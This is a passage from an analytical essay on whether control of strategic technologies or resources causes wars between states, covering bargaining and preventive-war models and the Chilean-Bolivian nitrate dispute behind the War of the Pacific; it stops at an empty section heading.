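# Does Control over a Strategic Technology or Resource Cause War Between States?

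## What counts as a war caused by a technology or a resource

People often explain wars between states by a material thing that both sides wanted, such as an oilfield, a canal, a railway or a desert containing fertiliser. People now also predict wars over advanced artificial intelligence and the factories that make its chips. But people use phrases like "a war over oil" to mean quite different things, so these phrases need a definite meaning before anyone can test such explanations.

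The number of wars attributed to oil can vary widely depending on whether one counts only conquest or every link between oil and war. In *Fueling the Fire* (2013), the political scientist Jeff Colgan linked between one-quarter and one-half of the interstate wars since 1973 to at least one of eight oil-related mechanisms. Only one of the eight, a state trying to take another's reserves by force, is what most people mean by a war for oil, and Colgan thinks the threat of it is often exaggerated. Another is oil wealth that keeps an aggressive ruler secure at home. In a policy brief, Colgan (2013) also lists clashes over shipping lanes and pipelines, and resentment of foreign workers that helps extremist groups recruit. Harvard's Belfer Center, summarising the argument, faulted both sides of the American debate about the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003 for focusing too much on possession of the reserves.

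### What makes an asset strategic

Governments call all sorts of things strategic, and the word has never had an agreed meaning. The political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is how useful the asset is to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is an effect of a purchase or an investment on people other than those who decide on it, so a firm or a single branch of the armed forces does not take it into account. Nationalization here means how much that effect helps or hurts one nation relative to its rivals, not state ownership.

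Because the factors are multiplied, a zero on any one of them makes the product zero. The M240 machine gun matters a great deal to an infantry platoon, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so Ding and Dafoe do not count it as strategic. Wheat is also not strategic, for much the same reason. Basic research in medicine has large benefits that no firm can capture, but it does not qualify because those benefits reach rival nations too.

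Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which the externality can arise. Under the cumulative logic, early investment builds on itself until latecomers can hardly enter the field. Their example is aircraft engines since 1945. Despite government support, Chinese defence firms still lagged behind the leading producers when the article appeared, because research is so expensive and learning is so slow. Under the infrastructure logic, an asset benefits the whole economy or the whole military, and whoever builds it receives only part of the gain. American railroads between 1850 and 1890 let workers move, let factories grow larger and carried food to distant markets. The dependency logic covers essential goods that have few substitutes and few suppliers, so that an enemy could cut them off. Germany needed nitrates for explosives, and Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply. The British blockade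 stopped the shipments to Germany during the First World War.

On this account, no asset is strategic in itself, so whether it counts as strategic can change over time. For example, uranium ore may have fallen under the dependency logic for some countries early in the nuclear age, until it turned out to be plentiful and widespread.

Ding and Dafoe designed their formula to help officials decide what deserves attention at the top of government, and it does not predict war. For example, nuclear weapons can score low because states may already have taken every externality into account, yet a rival's bomb programme could obviously be a reason to attack. A looser definition suits the study of war better: a strategic asset is a technology, resource or piece of infrastructure whose control matters to a state's power or security in ways that private firms do not take into account. The three logics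 are still a useful guide to what a government might fear. It has reason to fear a cut-off if the state depends on a few foreign suppliers, or a lasting disadvantage if a rival's lead is cumulative.

### Wars, disputes and colonial campaigns

The usual definitions of war come from the Correlates of War Project, whose data start in 1816. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that kills at least 1,000 of their members within twelve months. That count includes soldiers who die of wounds, or of disease in the war zone, but not civilians. In an interstate war, states do most of the fighting on both sides. A state counts as a participant once 100 of its troops have died or it has put 1,000 into active combat. The death tolls are estimates, and where historians give only total casualties, the coders assume three wounded for each one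 killed.

Most armed confrontations between states never become wars. Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996), in *Militarized Interstate Disputes, 1816–1992*, defined a militarized interstate dispute as a case in which one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force short of war against another. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers such cases up to 2014. Military Wiki classes the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a war, and the bombings and clashes over the Iraqi no-fly zones in the 1990s as a dispute. By the same rule, an air raid that wrecks one installation and kills a few dozen people is a dispute, no matter how important the installation was.

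The invasion of Iraq also shows what the interstate category excludes. The project dates the end of that war to 2 May 2003, with the defeat of Saddam Hussein's government. It classifies the fight between the coalition and the Iraqi resistance, which begins the next day, as an extra-state war, its term for a war between a state and a non-state opponent outside its borders.

Colonial wars belong in that category too. Sarkees (2023), in *Extra-state Wars (Version 4.0)*, divides them into colonial wars proper, in which a colony or protectorate usually rebels, and imperial wars, in which a state usually tries to colonise an independent people that the project does not recognise as a state. Singer and Small separated these from interstate wars because they classified wars by the political status of the combatants and wanted to measure states' own experience of war. Because few governments had counted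 the dead on the other side, the early lists required 1,000 deaths among the state's own forces. They therefore left out wars in which an empire killed many thousands but lost only a few hundred. The project now counts the dead on both sides. Its list grew from 51 such wars in 1982 to 163, partly because of this change and partly because of new historical research and later wars.

Critics have also challenged the rule for what counts as a state. Under the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025), an entity before 1920 needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France. Fazal, in *State Membership in the International System*, responds to the complaint that this rule is extremely Eurocentric by adding polities that had a treaty of alliance, commerce or navigation with either power. Gleditsch's *A Revised List of Wars Between and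 Within Independent States, 1816-2002* (2004) uses another revised list of states and finds additional interstate wars. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* identifies 100 completely new states.

If a European army took a mining district from a kingdom that Britain and France had never recognised, the standard data list the war as imperial, not interstate. There is a case for separating the two kinds, since an empire had less reason to bargain with an opponent whose statehood it denied. But a count of interstate resource wars leaves out the colonial ones, so a low count does not show that conquest for resources is rare.

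The data are also of limited use for identifying causes. The project names an initiator for each war, meaning the side whose forces made the first attack in strength, but Small and Singer warned that this does not establish who caused the war. Gibler and Miller rebuilt the dispute data after finding "an overwhelming number of errors" (*The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*, 2023). Their main file records dates, participants, actions and deaths, but not the issue at stake, which they were still collecting. The interstate list in the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816–2007* (2010) ends in 2007, so it omits more recent wars.

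### Five roles an asset can play

Water researchers already distinguish between the ways a resource can be involved in violence. The Pacific Institute's *Water Conflict* database sorts events by whether water was the trigger, the weapon or the casualty. Without these categories, a bombed reservoir and a fight over a well would look like the same evidence for "water wars". *Water Conflict Chronology 2025 Update* (Shimabuku, Gleick and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of over 2,750 events across more than 4,500 years.

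For strategic assets in general, five roles cover most of what happens:

- The asset is the object of the war. The attacker fights in order to take it and keep it. A major war begun mainly to seize another state's resource is a classic resource war.
- The asset is the source of a feared power shift. A rival is about to gain something that will make it much stronger, and the attacker strikes while it still has the advantage. It may have no wish to own the thing. This is a form of preventive war.
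- The asset is a supply under threat. The attacker depends on something that others can withhold, and it fights to protect the supply or to capture a replacement, possibly in a different country from the one that threatened the cut-off.
- The asset is a means of fighting, as a railway is when it carries troops to the front.
- The asset is a target in a war begun for other reasons. Chilean nitrates were this in 1914–1918. They were strategic by any reckoning, and Britain choked off the German supply, but Britain had not gone to war over nitrates.

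The asset is a cause only in the first three cases, where it is part of the reason for starting the war. When it is a means of fighting or a target, it affects how the war goes or which places are attacked.

A technology or resource can make a war possible without being the reason for fighting. A new weapon or railway may make an attack so much easier that a government begins a war it would otherwise have thought hopeless. That seems true of some wars, and a similar point applies to the oil money that protects an aggressive ruler in Colgan's list. Calling these enabling conditions "causes" is defensible, since the war would not have happened without them, but almost every modern war would then count as caused by oil, because armies run on it.

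An asset can have several roles in the same war, and its role can differ for each side. The roles of target and feared power shift are especially easy to confuse because the asset can end up destroyed in both cases. They differ in whether the wish to destroy the asset started the fighting.

### Evidence that the asset was the cause

Records of what decision-makers said to each other in private are the best evidence, where they survive. Public speeches are less reliable because a government that wants an oilfield will give a nobler reason for fighting, and its critics will blame oil whatever its motive. Cabinet minutes, diaries and orders are better, though a minister may bring up oil only to win over a colleague who cares about it. For recent cases, the archives are mostly closed.

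It also matters whether the attacker had tried to buy the asset or bargain for access. The bargaining model of war starts from the premise that war is costly, so both sides would usually prefer some peaceful division to fighting. A government that never asked for a supply contract, or turned down a generous one, probably wanted something else. One that negotiated for months while its suppliers closed their ports to it looks more like a state fighting for supplies, although it may have rejected reasonable terms because it did not trust the other side to keep them.

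Another test is whether the war would probably have come without the asset. The answer is always a judgement, but one can inform it by checking whether the same two states had fought or nearly fought before the asset had any value, and whether they had other quarrels serious enough to go to war over. If the war would probably have come anyway, that counts heavily against the asset as its cause. The opposite answer is weaker evidence, because a war may also have been unlikely without an asset that was only a means of fighting it, so the motive has to be shown separately.

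Finally, a war over an asset should begin where and when that asset was at stake. An invasion that heads straight for the mines a few weeks after control of them changes fits the claim much better than one that starts at the other end of the country ten years later. On its own, this is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because a general who is going to war anyway has good reason to seize the enemy's mines first.

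### Why location proves little

The most common argument that a war was fought over a resource is that the fighting took place somewhere rich in it. The political scientist Emily Meierding has argued against this reasoning in the case of oil, and her argument applies just as well to minerals or factories.

One difficulty is that wars can occur in resource-rich places by chance. Suppose that 40% of the world's disputed borderlands contain oil or some mineral worth mining. Then about 40% of wars over borderlands would take place in such areas even if no government cared about what was underground. A list of wars in resource-rich places therefore tells us little unless we compare it with disputes in resource-poor places, both those that led to war and those that did not.

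The order of events can also mislead. Two neighbours may contest a province for fifty-five years, because of the people who live there or a badly drawn treaty, before a company finds gas in it. If war comes five years after that, newspapers will call it a war over gas. The discovery may have contributed by making both governments less willing to compromise, but showing this would require evidence that their demands or military plans changed after the find.

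Resource-rich land also tends to attract fighting for reasons unrelated to why the war began. Armies can use the roads, ports and railways that serve a mine, and capturing the mine cuts off income that pays for the enemy's troops. A battle for an oilfield in the third year of a war is therefore poor evidence about the decision to start it. If an occupier keeps the oilfield after the armistice, that shows it values the oil, as almost any state would, but does not show why it invaded.

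## Why states fight over things they could share or buy

Two states can share the income from an oilfield, and one can sell a canal to the other. The political scientist James Fearon built the bargaining model of war on the puzzle of why states sometimes fight instead. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he points out that explaining a war requires showing both that a government expected to gain from it and why that government could not get as much from a deal that spared both sides the losses of fighting.

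Suppose states A and B both want an asset worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole asset with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both of them than fighting. The width of that range, 20, equals the combined cost of the war. In Fearon's general version, the asset is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB. The range runs from p − cA to p + cB.

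This holds even when one side is badly dissatisfied. If A has only 30 of the 100, it has good reason to threaten war, but B would do better to hand over another 20 than to fight. It also holds for very valuable assets. If the asset is worth 1,000 and the costs stay at 10, a deal can give A anything from 590 to 610. That range is only 2% of the asset's value, so the two sides may well miss it, but a peaceful deal is still possible.

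Fearon assumes that leaders would rather have half the asset than a coin toss for all of it. He thinks almost all leaders would, with Hitler as a possible exception. He also assumes that the two sides can divide the asset as finely as they like.

### Bluffs and indivisible prizes

Each state knows things about its own army and resolve that the other does not. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each expects to lose 10 by fighting. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A will not take less than 50 and B will not take less than 60, so no division satisfies both. They could in principle share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength while negotiating and to hide its plans in case it soon has to fight.

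Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan also had much better intelligence than Russia. Japan could not tell the Russians how good its army was, because they would not have believed it. Explaining how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

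War can also happen when two states agree on their chances of winning but one does not know how much war would cost the other. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost A 10. A thinks war would cost B either 10 or 35, with equal probability. B would accept a demand for 70 in either case, but would accept a demand for 95 only if its costs are high, and would otherwise fight. Demanding 95 is worth 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 50 = 72.5 to A, which is more than 70, so A demands 95 and accepts an even chance of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing its costs, because it would claim they were low either way. To be believed, it would have to do something a less determined state would not dare to do, such as mobilising its troops, and that can itself bring on the war.

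It is unclear how often hidden military strength matters. If it often did, leaders should become less confident of victory when an enemy refuses to back down, and Fearon knows of no clear case in which they did. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that uncertainty is also a poor explanation of long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side knows what the other can do. It also does not fit Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts Fearon's conditions as necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

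Fearon accepts that states could in principle fight over something that seems impossible to divide, but he doubts that this happens often, because states can pay each other or trade concessions on different issues. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

Powell argues that a deal exists even if the asset is indivisible and neither side can pay the other for it. A and B could draw lots, with A having a 60% chance of winning. A would then expect 60 instead of the 50 it expects from war, and B would expect 40 instead of 30. States do not settle disputes over provinces this way because the loser would still have its army and could fight anyway. Powell classes indivisibility as a commitment problem because a bargain exists but one side will have the power and the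 motive to break it.

### Preventive war

Commitment problems are most serious when one state is growing stronger. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know that the promise will be worthless once the balance of power has shifted.

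Fearon and Powell both worked out when a shift in power leads to war. Suppose an asset yields 1 in each period and two states both value next period's income at 0.9 of this period's (a discount factor of 0.9). Owning the asset for good is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. One state is in decline and would win a war with probability 0.6 now, but only 0.2 from the next period on. A war costs it 1, and the winner keeps the asset for good.

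War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the declining state. If it waits, war will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so the rising state will have no reason to offer it more than that later. In the present period, the rising state can hand over at most the whole yield, 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (2 − 1) = 1.9, which is less than 5, so the declining state attacks. The rising state will later have enough income to compensate its rival, but nobody can force it to do so once it is strong.

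In general, the declining state attacks if

p₁V − c > 1 + δ × (p₂V − c, or 0 if that is larger)

where p₁ and p₂ are its chances of winning now and later, c is its cost of war, δ is the discount factor and V = 1/(1 − δ) is the value of owning the asset for good. The zero is there because the declining state does not have to fight later. It can always give way and get nothing.

| Later chance of winning | Cost of war | Value of war now | Most that peace can be worth | Result |
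|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 1.9 | attack |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4.6 | attack |
| 0.55 | 1 | 5 | 5.05 | peace |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | attack |
| 0.2 | 7 | −1 | 1 | peace |

If war costs the declining state 1, it stays at peace only if its later chance of winning is above about 0.54, so a drop of six percentage points is enough to make it attack. If its later chance is 0.2, it stays at peace only if war costs it at least 5, half of everything the asset will ever yield. Under Fearon's published inequality, which leaves out the option of giving way, the cost would have to be at least 32.

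These calculations assume that the rising state will drive the hardest possible bargain later. Powell's test makes peace easier to sustain by assuming that the rising state will keep only what it could secure by fighting. If the rising state would also lose 1 from war, it could secure 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 next period, leaving 3 for the declining state. Peace could be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the declining state, which is still less than 5. On this test, war is unavoidable only if the declining state's later chance of winning is below about 0.34. Between 0.34 and 0.54, the outcome depends on which side can dictate terms after the shift.

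Powell's more general condition is that there will be war if the amount the rising state could secure by force grows, after discounting, by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the rising state could secure 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 now and 7 next period, so the discounted growth is 0.9 × 7 − 3 = 3.3, which is more than the 2 saved by not fighting.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.6 to 0.2 over eight periods, by 0.05 per period. The rising state can keep the peace throughout by giving the declining state 0.95 of the yield in the first period and less in each later one. In this model, a rival's slow economic growth is therefore much less dangerous than a weapon that will be ready next year.

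Fearon stresses that the declining state in the model may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. He also points out that the rising state may be able to avoid war by giving away or limiting the source of its new strength. For this reason, states that gained territory in classical European diplomacy sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Giving up strength is much harder when it comes from a growing population than when it comes from a fortress or factory, which a state can hand over or dismantle.

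In the example, the balance of power shifts by itself, but states often shift it deliberately. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that decides whether to invest in military strength. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of attack should deter the state from investing. The risk of war is greatest when the rival suspects an investment but cannot be sure, so hidden information and commitment problems can combine to cause war.

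Another objection, from Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), is that existing commitment theories do not explain why wars stop. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that an explanation of why wars begin should also explain why they end. If nobody could trust the rising state before the war, it is hard to see what fighting changes, unless it destroys one of the states. The numerical example avoids this problem only by assuming that the winner keeps the asset for good.

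Two related commitment problems can arise without a rising power. One is the temptation to pre-empt, which means attacking because the enemy seems about to strike. In the earlier example of an asset worth 100, if A would win with probability 0.75 by striking first but only 0.45 if B struck first, A will refuse anything below 65 and B anything below 45. Peaceful divisions that beat war still exist, but in each of them at least one side would do even better by striking first. Fearon doubts that this temptation is often enough to cause war by itself. In July 1914 leaders thought that striking first mattered enormously, but they had been living at peace with the same weapons.

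States can also go to war to escape the cost of deterring each other. Suppose two very patient states together spend 22% of their joint income each year on deterrence, and a war would permanently reduce that income by 20%. According to Powell's model, at least one of them would do better to fight, since the winner could stop paying for deterrence. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

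### Assets that create power

Some assets make a state richer, and others also make that state more likely to win the next war. The second kind is harder to divide. If state A gets a larger share of a vineyard's profits this year, state B is poorer but can bargain about as well next year. If A gets a mountain pass overlooking B's capital, A can demand more next year.

The arithmetic is the same as for preventive war, except that the concession itself causes the state's decline. If handing over the pass would cut B's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.2, B can fight now and expect 5, or concede and get at most 1.9. B may therefore fight rather than grant even a small request, although both sides would be better off if A could commit to asking for nothing more.

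Before the Winter War of 1939, the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that this fear contributed to the war.

But in later work that Powell describes, Fearon found that two states never fight if each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. One state keeps asking for a little more, and the other keeps giving way because each request leaves it no worse off than war would. War requires a concession that cannot be made smaller and that suddenly changes each state's chances of winning. In Fearon's model, a sudden change of any size can be enough to cause war if the states are patient.

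Powell thinks this result depends on how Fearon modelled the losses from fighting. If war destroys a fixed fraction d of the benefits, a small jump in the chance of winning is still enough to cause war when the dissatisfied state also dictates the terms. When the other side dictates them, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, that is 25 percentage points, and few rivers or ridges would change a state's chance of winning by that much.

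This suggests that the most worrying strategic assets are those that shift power suddenly and are hard to share. Oil revenue can pay for an army, but it does so gradually, and states can divide it in any proportion. A technology that gives its owner little until it works, and then a great deal, is more like the mountain pass. Assets that follow Ding and Dafoe's cumulative logic, in which an early lead builds on itself, raise the same concern, although a lead that takes twenty years to build leaves time for a series of smaller deals.

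### Supplies that may be cut off

A state that buys what it needs abroad has a different commitment problem, since its supplier cannot guarantee future sales. Liberals have long argued that trade makes war less likely because war would interrupt it. Realists answer that dependence makes a state vulnerable and gives it a reason to seize what it needs. The political scientist Dale Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), argues that dependence can lead to either peace or war, depending on a state's trade expectations, meaning its beliefs about whether it will still be able to buy what it needs. A dependent state has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but it may prefer to fight while it still has stocks if it expects to be shut out.

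Suppose continued trade is worth 100 to a state, and a cut-off is worth −60 because its industry relies on the imports. A war to capture its own supply is worth 20 on average. The state prefers war if it thinks the chance of continued trade is below one half. The current volume of trade may be no guide to that chance. A larger loss from a cut-off raises the threshold, so the most dependent states should react most strongly to bad news about future trade.

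Expectations about trade can also worsen in a spiral. A buyer that fears being cut off builds up its forces, and its alarmed supplier restricts sales, which confirms the buyer's fear. Japan before its attack in 1941 is the best-known possible example. The theory is hard to test because a government that wants war for other reasons will also complain that foreigners are choking its economy.

*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov, Tsyvinski and colleagues, 2012) models a country that owns an exhaustible resource and another that can either buy it or invade. In the model, whether the danger of war grows as the resource runs out depends largely on the elasticity of demand, which measures how far buyers cut back when the price rises. If the elasticity is 0.5, halving the quantity on sale quadruples the price, so buyers spend twice as much in total. The incentive to invade then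 grows as the stock shrinks, and war may become inevitable. If the elasticity is 2, halving the quantity raises the price by only about 41%, so total spending falls and the incentive to invade weakens.

Market structure affects the risk of war because private firms do not take that risk into account. When many firms compete, each extracts at the rate that suits it, even though their combined extraction brings an invasion closer. This is the kind of externality Ding and Dafoe had in mind. A government that controls prices and quantities can slow extraction and offer the buyer terms that are better than war. But government control can also cause a war that competitive markets would have avoided. The seller cannot commit to future terms, so the buyer has to stay armed to get good ones, and it may find invading once cheaper than continuing to arm.

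According to this theory, a resource with good substitutes should become less likely to cause war as it gets scarcer. Demand for oil is inelastic over a few months but much less so over decades, as people replace cars and power stations. The theory therefore fits a sudden shortage of something irreplaceable better than the gradual depletion that writers on resource wars usually have in mind.

### Whether conquest pays

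The examples so far assume that the winner gets the asset in working order. The bargaining range is wider if the attacker would get a damaged or less useful asset. Suppose B holds the original asset, worth 100, but A could get only 40 out of it after seizing it by force. War is then worth 0.6 × 40 − 10 = 14 to A instead of 50, and both states would prefer any division that gives A between 14 and 70 to war.

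Peter Liberman, in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), argued that conquerors can extract a great deal from modern industrial societies if they are ruthless enough. His cases include German rule in western Europe during the Second World War, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. Modern economies produce a large surplus above subsistence, and an occupier can collect much of it through the existing administration. Modern states also have police forces and communications that help an occupier suppress resistance. The French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 was less successful, which Liberman attributes to insufficient coercion rather than any general difficulty in exploiting industry.

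Stephen Brooks, in *Producing Security* (2005), replied that production has changed since those cases. Multinational companies now make a single product across many countries, so a conqueror may get a factory without the designs, components or customers that made it valuable. Foreign investors would leave, and it is hard to force skilled people to invent things. Brooks limits the claim to the most advanced economies, which excludes countries that depend on farming or mining. An oil well needs much less cooperation from local people than a research laboratory does.

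I think both arguments can be right about different assets, but neither covers every motive for war. They matter most when the attacker wants the asset for itself. An attacker that only wants to deny the asset to a rival does not need it to work afterwards, so a preventive war can make sense even if the attacker can't profit from conquest.

Leaders may also choose a war that is bad for their country if they enjoy the benefits while others bear the losses. Fearon leaves this case aside, though he considers it very important in practice. In one of Powell's models, a ruling faction may reject a deal that would be better for the country because winning a war would improve its chances of staying in power. Colgan's oil-rich rulers are a related case, because they can survive a failed military venture, so a war that is bad for the state may still be worthwhile for them.

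### Trade barriers in place of war

A rising state may be able to prevent an attack by making the prize less valuable for a while. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, Liu and Wen (2021) model two states that share a market, in which the rising state decides whether to remove its trade barriers. Removing them permanently enlarges the market but also gives the declining state more to win in a preventive war. "War" here mainly means a trade war fought with embargoes or very high tariffs, although the model can also describe a military war.

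In the preventive war example, the market yields 1 per period under free trade, and the declining state attacks because war is worth 5 and peace at most 1.9. If barriers instead hold the yield down to 0.35, and a war would leave them in place permanently, war is worth only 0.6 × 3.5 − 1 = 1.1. Without a war, the rising state will remove the barriers once it has become stronger, so peace can be worth 0.35 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.25, and the declining state no longer attacks. With these numbers, barriers prevent the attack only if they hold the market below 38% of its potential.

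Trade barriers replace war only under fairly narrow conditions. The coming shift in power must be large enough to provoke an attack under free trade, because otherwise the rising state would open its market. The barriers must also reduce the declining state's potential gains from war enough to deter an attack. Finally, the rising state must prefer peace with less wealth to opening its market and fighting over it, which it may not if war would do little damage to either side. Liu and Wen's formulas, like Fearon's, leave out the option of giving way later, so they overstate how damaging a war would have to be for peace to hold.

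The model also depends on war destroying the chance to remove the barriers. Liu and Wen admit that permanent destruction is a strong assumption, but say a large reduction in the chance would be enough. If the winner could seize the market and open it at once, leaving the barriers in place would deter nobody. The same reasoning could apply to a state that leaves a mine undeveloped until it can defend the site, provided the invader could not develop the mine either.

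Their case study is trade between the United States and China. They argue that Chinese trade barriers helped to keep relations calm before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and that removing them made the market worth fighting over, which contributed to the trade war that began in 2018. The timing fits, but they also say that after 2001 the power shift accelerated and conflict became less damaging to the United States. Either change could have produced a trade war without the lower barriers.

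## Nitrates and the War of the Pacific, 1879–1884

In the War of the Pacific, Chile fought Bolivia and Peru and took the desert coast that supplied almost all the natural nitrate on the world market. Few wars come closer to a classic resource war. Farmers in Europe and North America used sodium nitrate as fertiliser, and manufacturers made explosives from it. Workers in the Atacama Desert dug up caliche, a nitrate-bearing crust near the surface, dissolved it in hot water and let the nitrate crystallise.

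Before the war, the nitrate deposits worth working lay in Tarapacá, the southernmost province of Peru, and in Bolivia's coastal province around the port of Antofagasta. Chile had some further south, but nobody knew if they would ever be profitable. In 1876, Bolivia's only nitrate works belonged to the Compañía de Salitres y Ferrocarril de Antofagasta, which had its head office in Chile. According to Ravest Mora's *La casa Gibbs y el monopolio salitrero peruano* (2008), the Chilean banker Agustín Edwards held 42% of the company and the London merchant house Antony Gibbs & Sons held 25%. Most people in the Antofagasta district were Chilean too. A census of November 1878, which Mayo cites in *La Compañía de Salitres de Antofagasta y la Guerra del Pacífico*, counted 8,507 people there, of whom 6,554 were Chilean and 1,226 Bolivian.

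Spain had never drawn a precise border through the desert, because both sides belonged to its empire. Gonzalo Bulnes's *Guerra del Pacífico*, the classic Chilean history of the war, describes how such vague borders led to disputes as the frontier lands gained value. Chile and Bolivia had no quarrel over the Atacama until people found guano there, dried seabird droppings that farmers also bought as fertiliser. In 1842 Chile claimed the guano as far north as the 23rd parallel. In 1863 Bolivia's president threatened war if Chile kept digging it. A treaty of 1866 set the border at the 24th parallel and gave each state half the export duties from the land between the 23rd and 25th.

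The arrangement for sharing duties worked badly, and in 1874 the two governments replaced it. Chile gave up its share of the duties north of the border, and Bolivia promised not to raise taxes on Chilean businesses there for 25 years. Bolivia kept the land and Chilean investors kept most of the profit, which is the sort of peaceful division the bargaining model predicts. But the deal depended on Bolivia keeping its promise for all 25 years, and the company could not move its railway and factory if Bolivia broke the promise.

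### From a tax to a war

On 14 February 1878, the Bolivian assembly approved the company's 1873 contract with the government on condition that the company pay at least ten centavos on every quintal (about 46 kilograms) of nitrate it exported. According to Origins' *The War of the Pacific and the Fate of South America*, Bolivia wanted the money partly to rebuild after the earthquake and tsunami of 1877. The local authorities were also short of money, and by August 1878 public employees in Antofagasta had gone six months without pay.

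The company could have afforded the tax. Bolivia later demanded 90,848 pesos for the period since February 1878, or roughly 8,700 a month. In the last eight months of 1877 the company had made a gross profit of about 84,000 a month, so the tax would have taken around a tenth of it. According to Ravest Mora, a quintal of nitrate cost 1.35 Chilean pesos to produce at Antofagasta in 1878 and almost 1.75 in Peru's state-owned works. Even with the tax, Antofagasta nitrate would have been cheaper to produce.

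If the Bolivian government was free to charge the company ten centavos, it could later charge much more. Peru had done this to its own private producers, imposing a duty of 1.60 soles per quintal that drove them out of the export trade. Bolivia and the company therefore faced a commitment problem, because even a generous compromise over the ten centavos would have left the company relying on another Bolivian promise.

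Chile protested, and Bolivia suspended the tax. On 8 November the Chilean foreign minister, Alejandro Fierro, sent a note threatening to declare the 1874 treaty void unless Bolivia repealed the law. Bolivia answered in December by ordering the prefect to collect the tax. It held that the dispute was a private matter for its own courts. In early January Chile proposed arbitration, provided that Bolivia did not collect the tax in the meantime, but on 11 January the Bolivian authorities seized the company's property and ordered the arrest of its manager. They scheduled an auction for 14 February.

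Bolivia then suspended the tax law again, but cancelled the company's contract and claimed the nitrate land for the state. The news reached the Chilean government on 11 February, and the cabinet ordered the occupation of Antofagasta the same day. Chilean troops landed on the morning of the auction and met no resistance.

Peru entered the war because of a secret defensive alliance it had signed with Bolivia in 1873. It offered to mediate, but Chile asked it to declare neutrality, which would have meant abandoning its ally. Chile declared war on both countries in April 1879. The alliance explains why a dispute over one company and a strip of coast became a war among three states, but not why Chile landed troops at Antofagasta. Historians disagree about whether Chile's leaders knew of the treaty when the troops landed. If they did, they were knowingly risking war with Peru as well.

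### Peru's nitrate monopoly

Peru also had an interest in the company. In 1875 it passed a law to buy out the nitrate works of Tarapacá, hoping to control output and keep the price high as its income from guano declined. The Antofagasta company was the one large producer Peru could not control. In 1876 an American businessman, John Meiggs, leased Bolivia's unclaimed deposits for 20 years at 10,000 bolivianos a month and passed the lease to Peru within months. The lease allowed the tenant to leave the deposits idle.

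The Chilean government maintained that Peru had caused the war by organising this monopoly and persuading Bolivia to tax the Chilean firm. The Gibbs firm's archives support the first claim better than the second. Thomas O'Brien found evidence there that Peru's president had personally urged Gibbs to hold down production at Antofagasta, and Ravest Mora shows that Gibbs tried repeatedly to do so from 1876 to 1878, despite resistance from Edwards and the other directors. In April 1878 the head of Gibbs warned his Valparaíso branch that refusing to limit production could lead to endless intrigue by Peru and Bolivia against the Chilean company. That company's managers suspected that such intrigue had already led to the tax. These letters are evidence of what well-informed businessmen feared, but none of them records a Peruvian request for the tax.

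Gibbs's investments also make it hard to believe the American secretary of state James Blaine, who called the conflict an English war against Peru with Chile as the instrument. Gibbs was the main British investor in the Antofagasta company, but the firm valued its stake there at £141,804 and the assets it had sold to the Peruvian state at £228,757. The firm stood to gain from the success of Peru's monopoly.

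In a letter printed in the notes to Ortega's *Nitrates, Chilean Entrepreneurs and the Origins of the War of the Pacific* (1984), Rafael Vial wrote from Lima in March 1879 that Peru opposed Chile because of competition from Chilean nitrate: "the Treaty is the pretext, nitrate is the motive". Vial was a Chilean writing to a leading advocate of a hard line, so he was not impartial.

### The company and the cabinet

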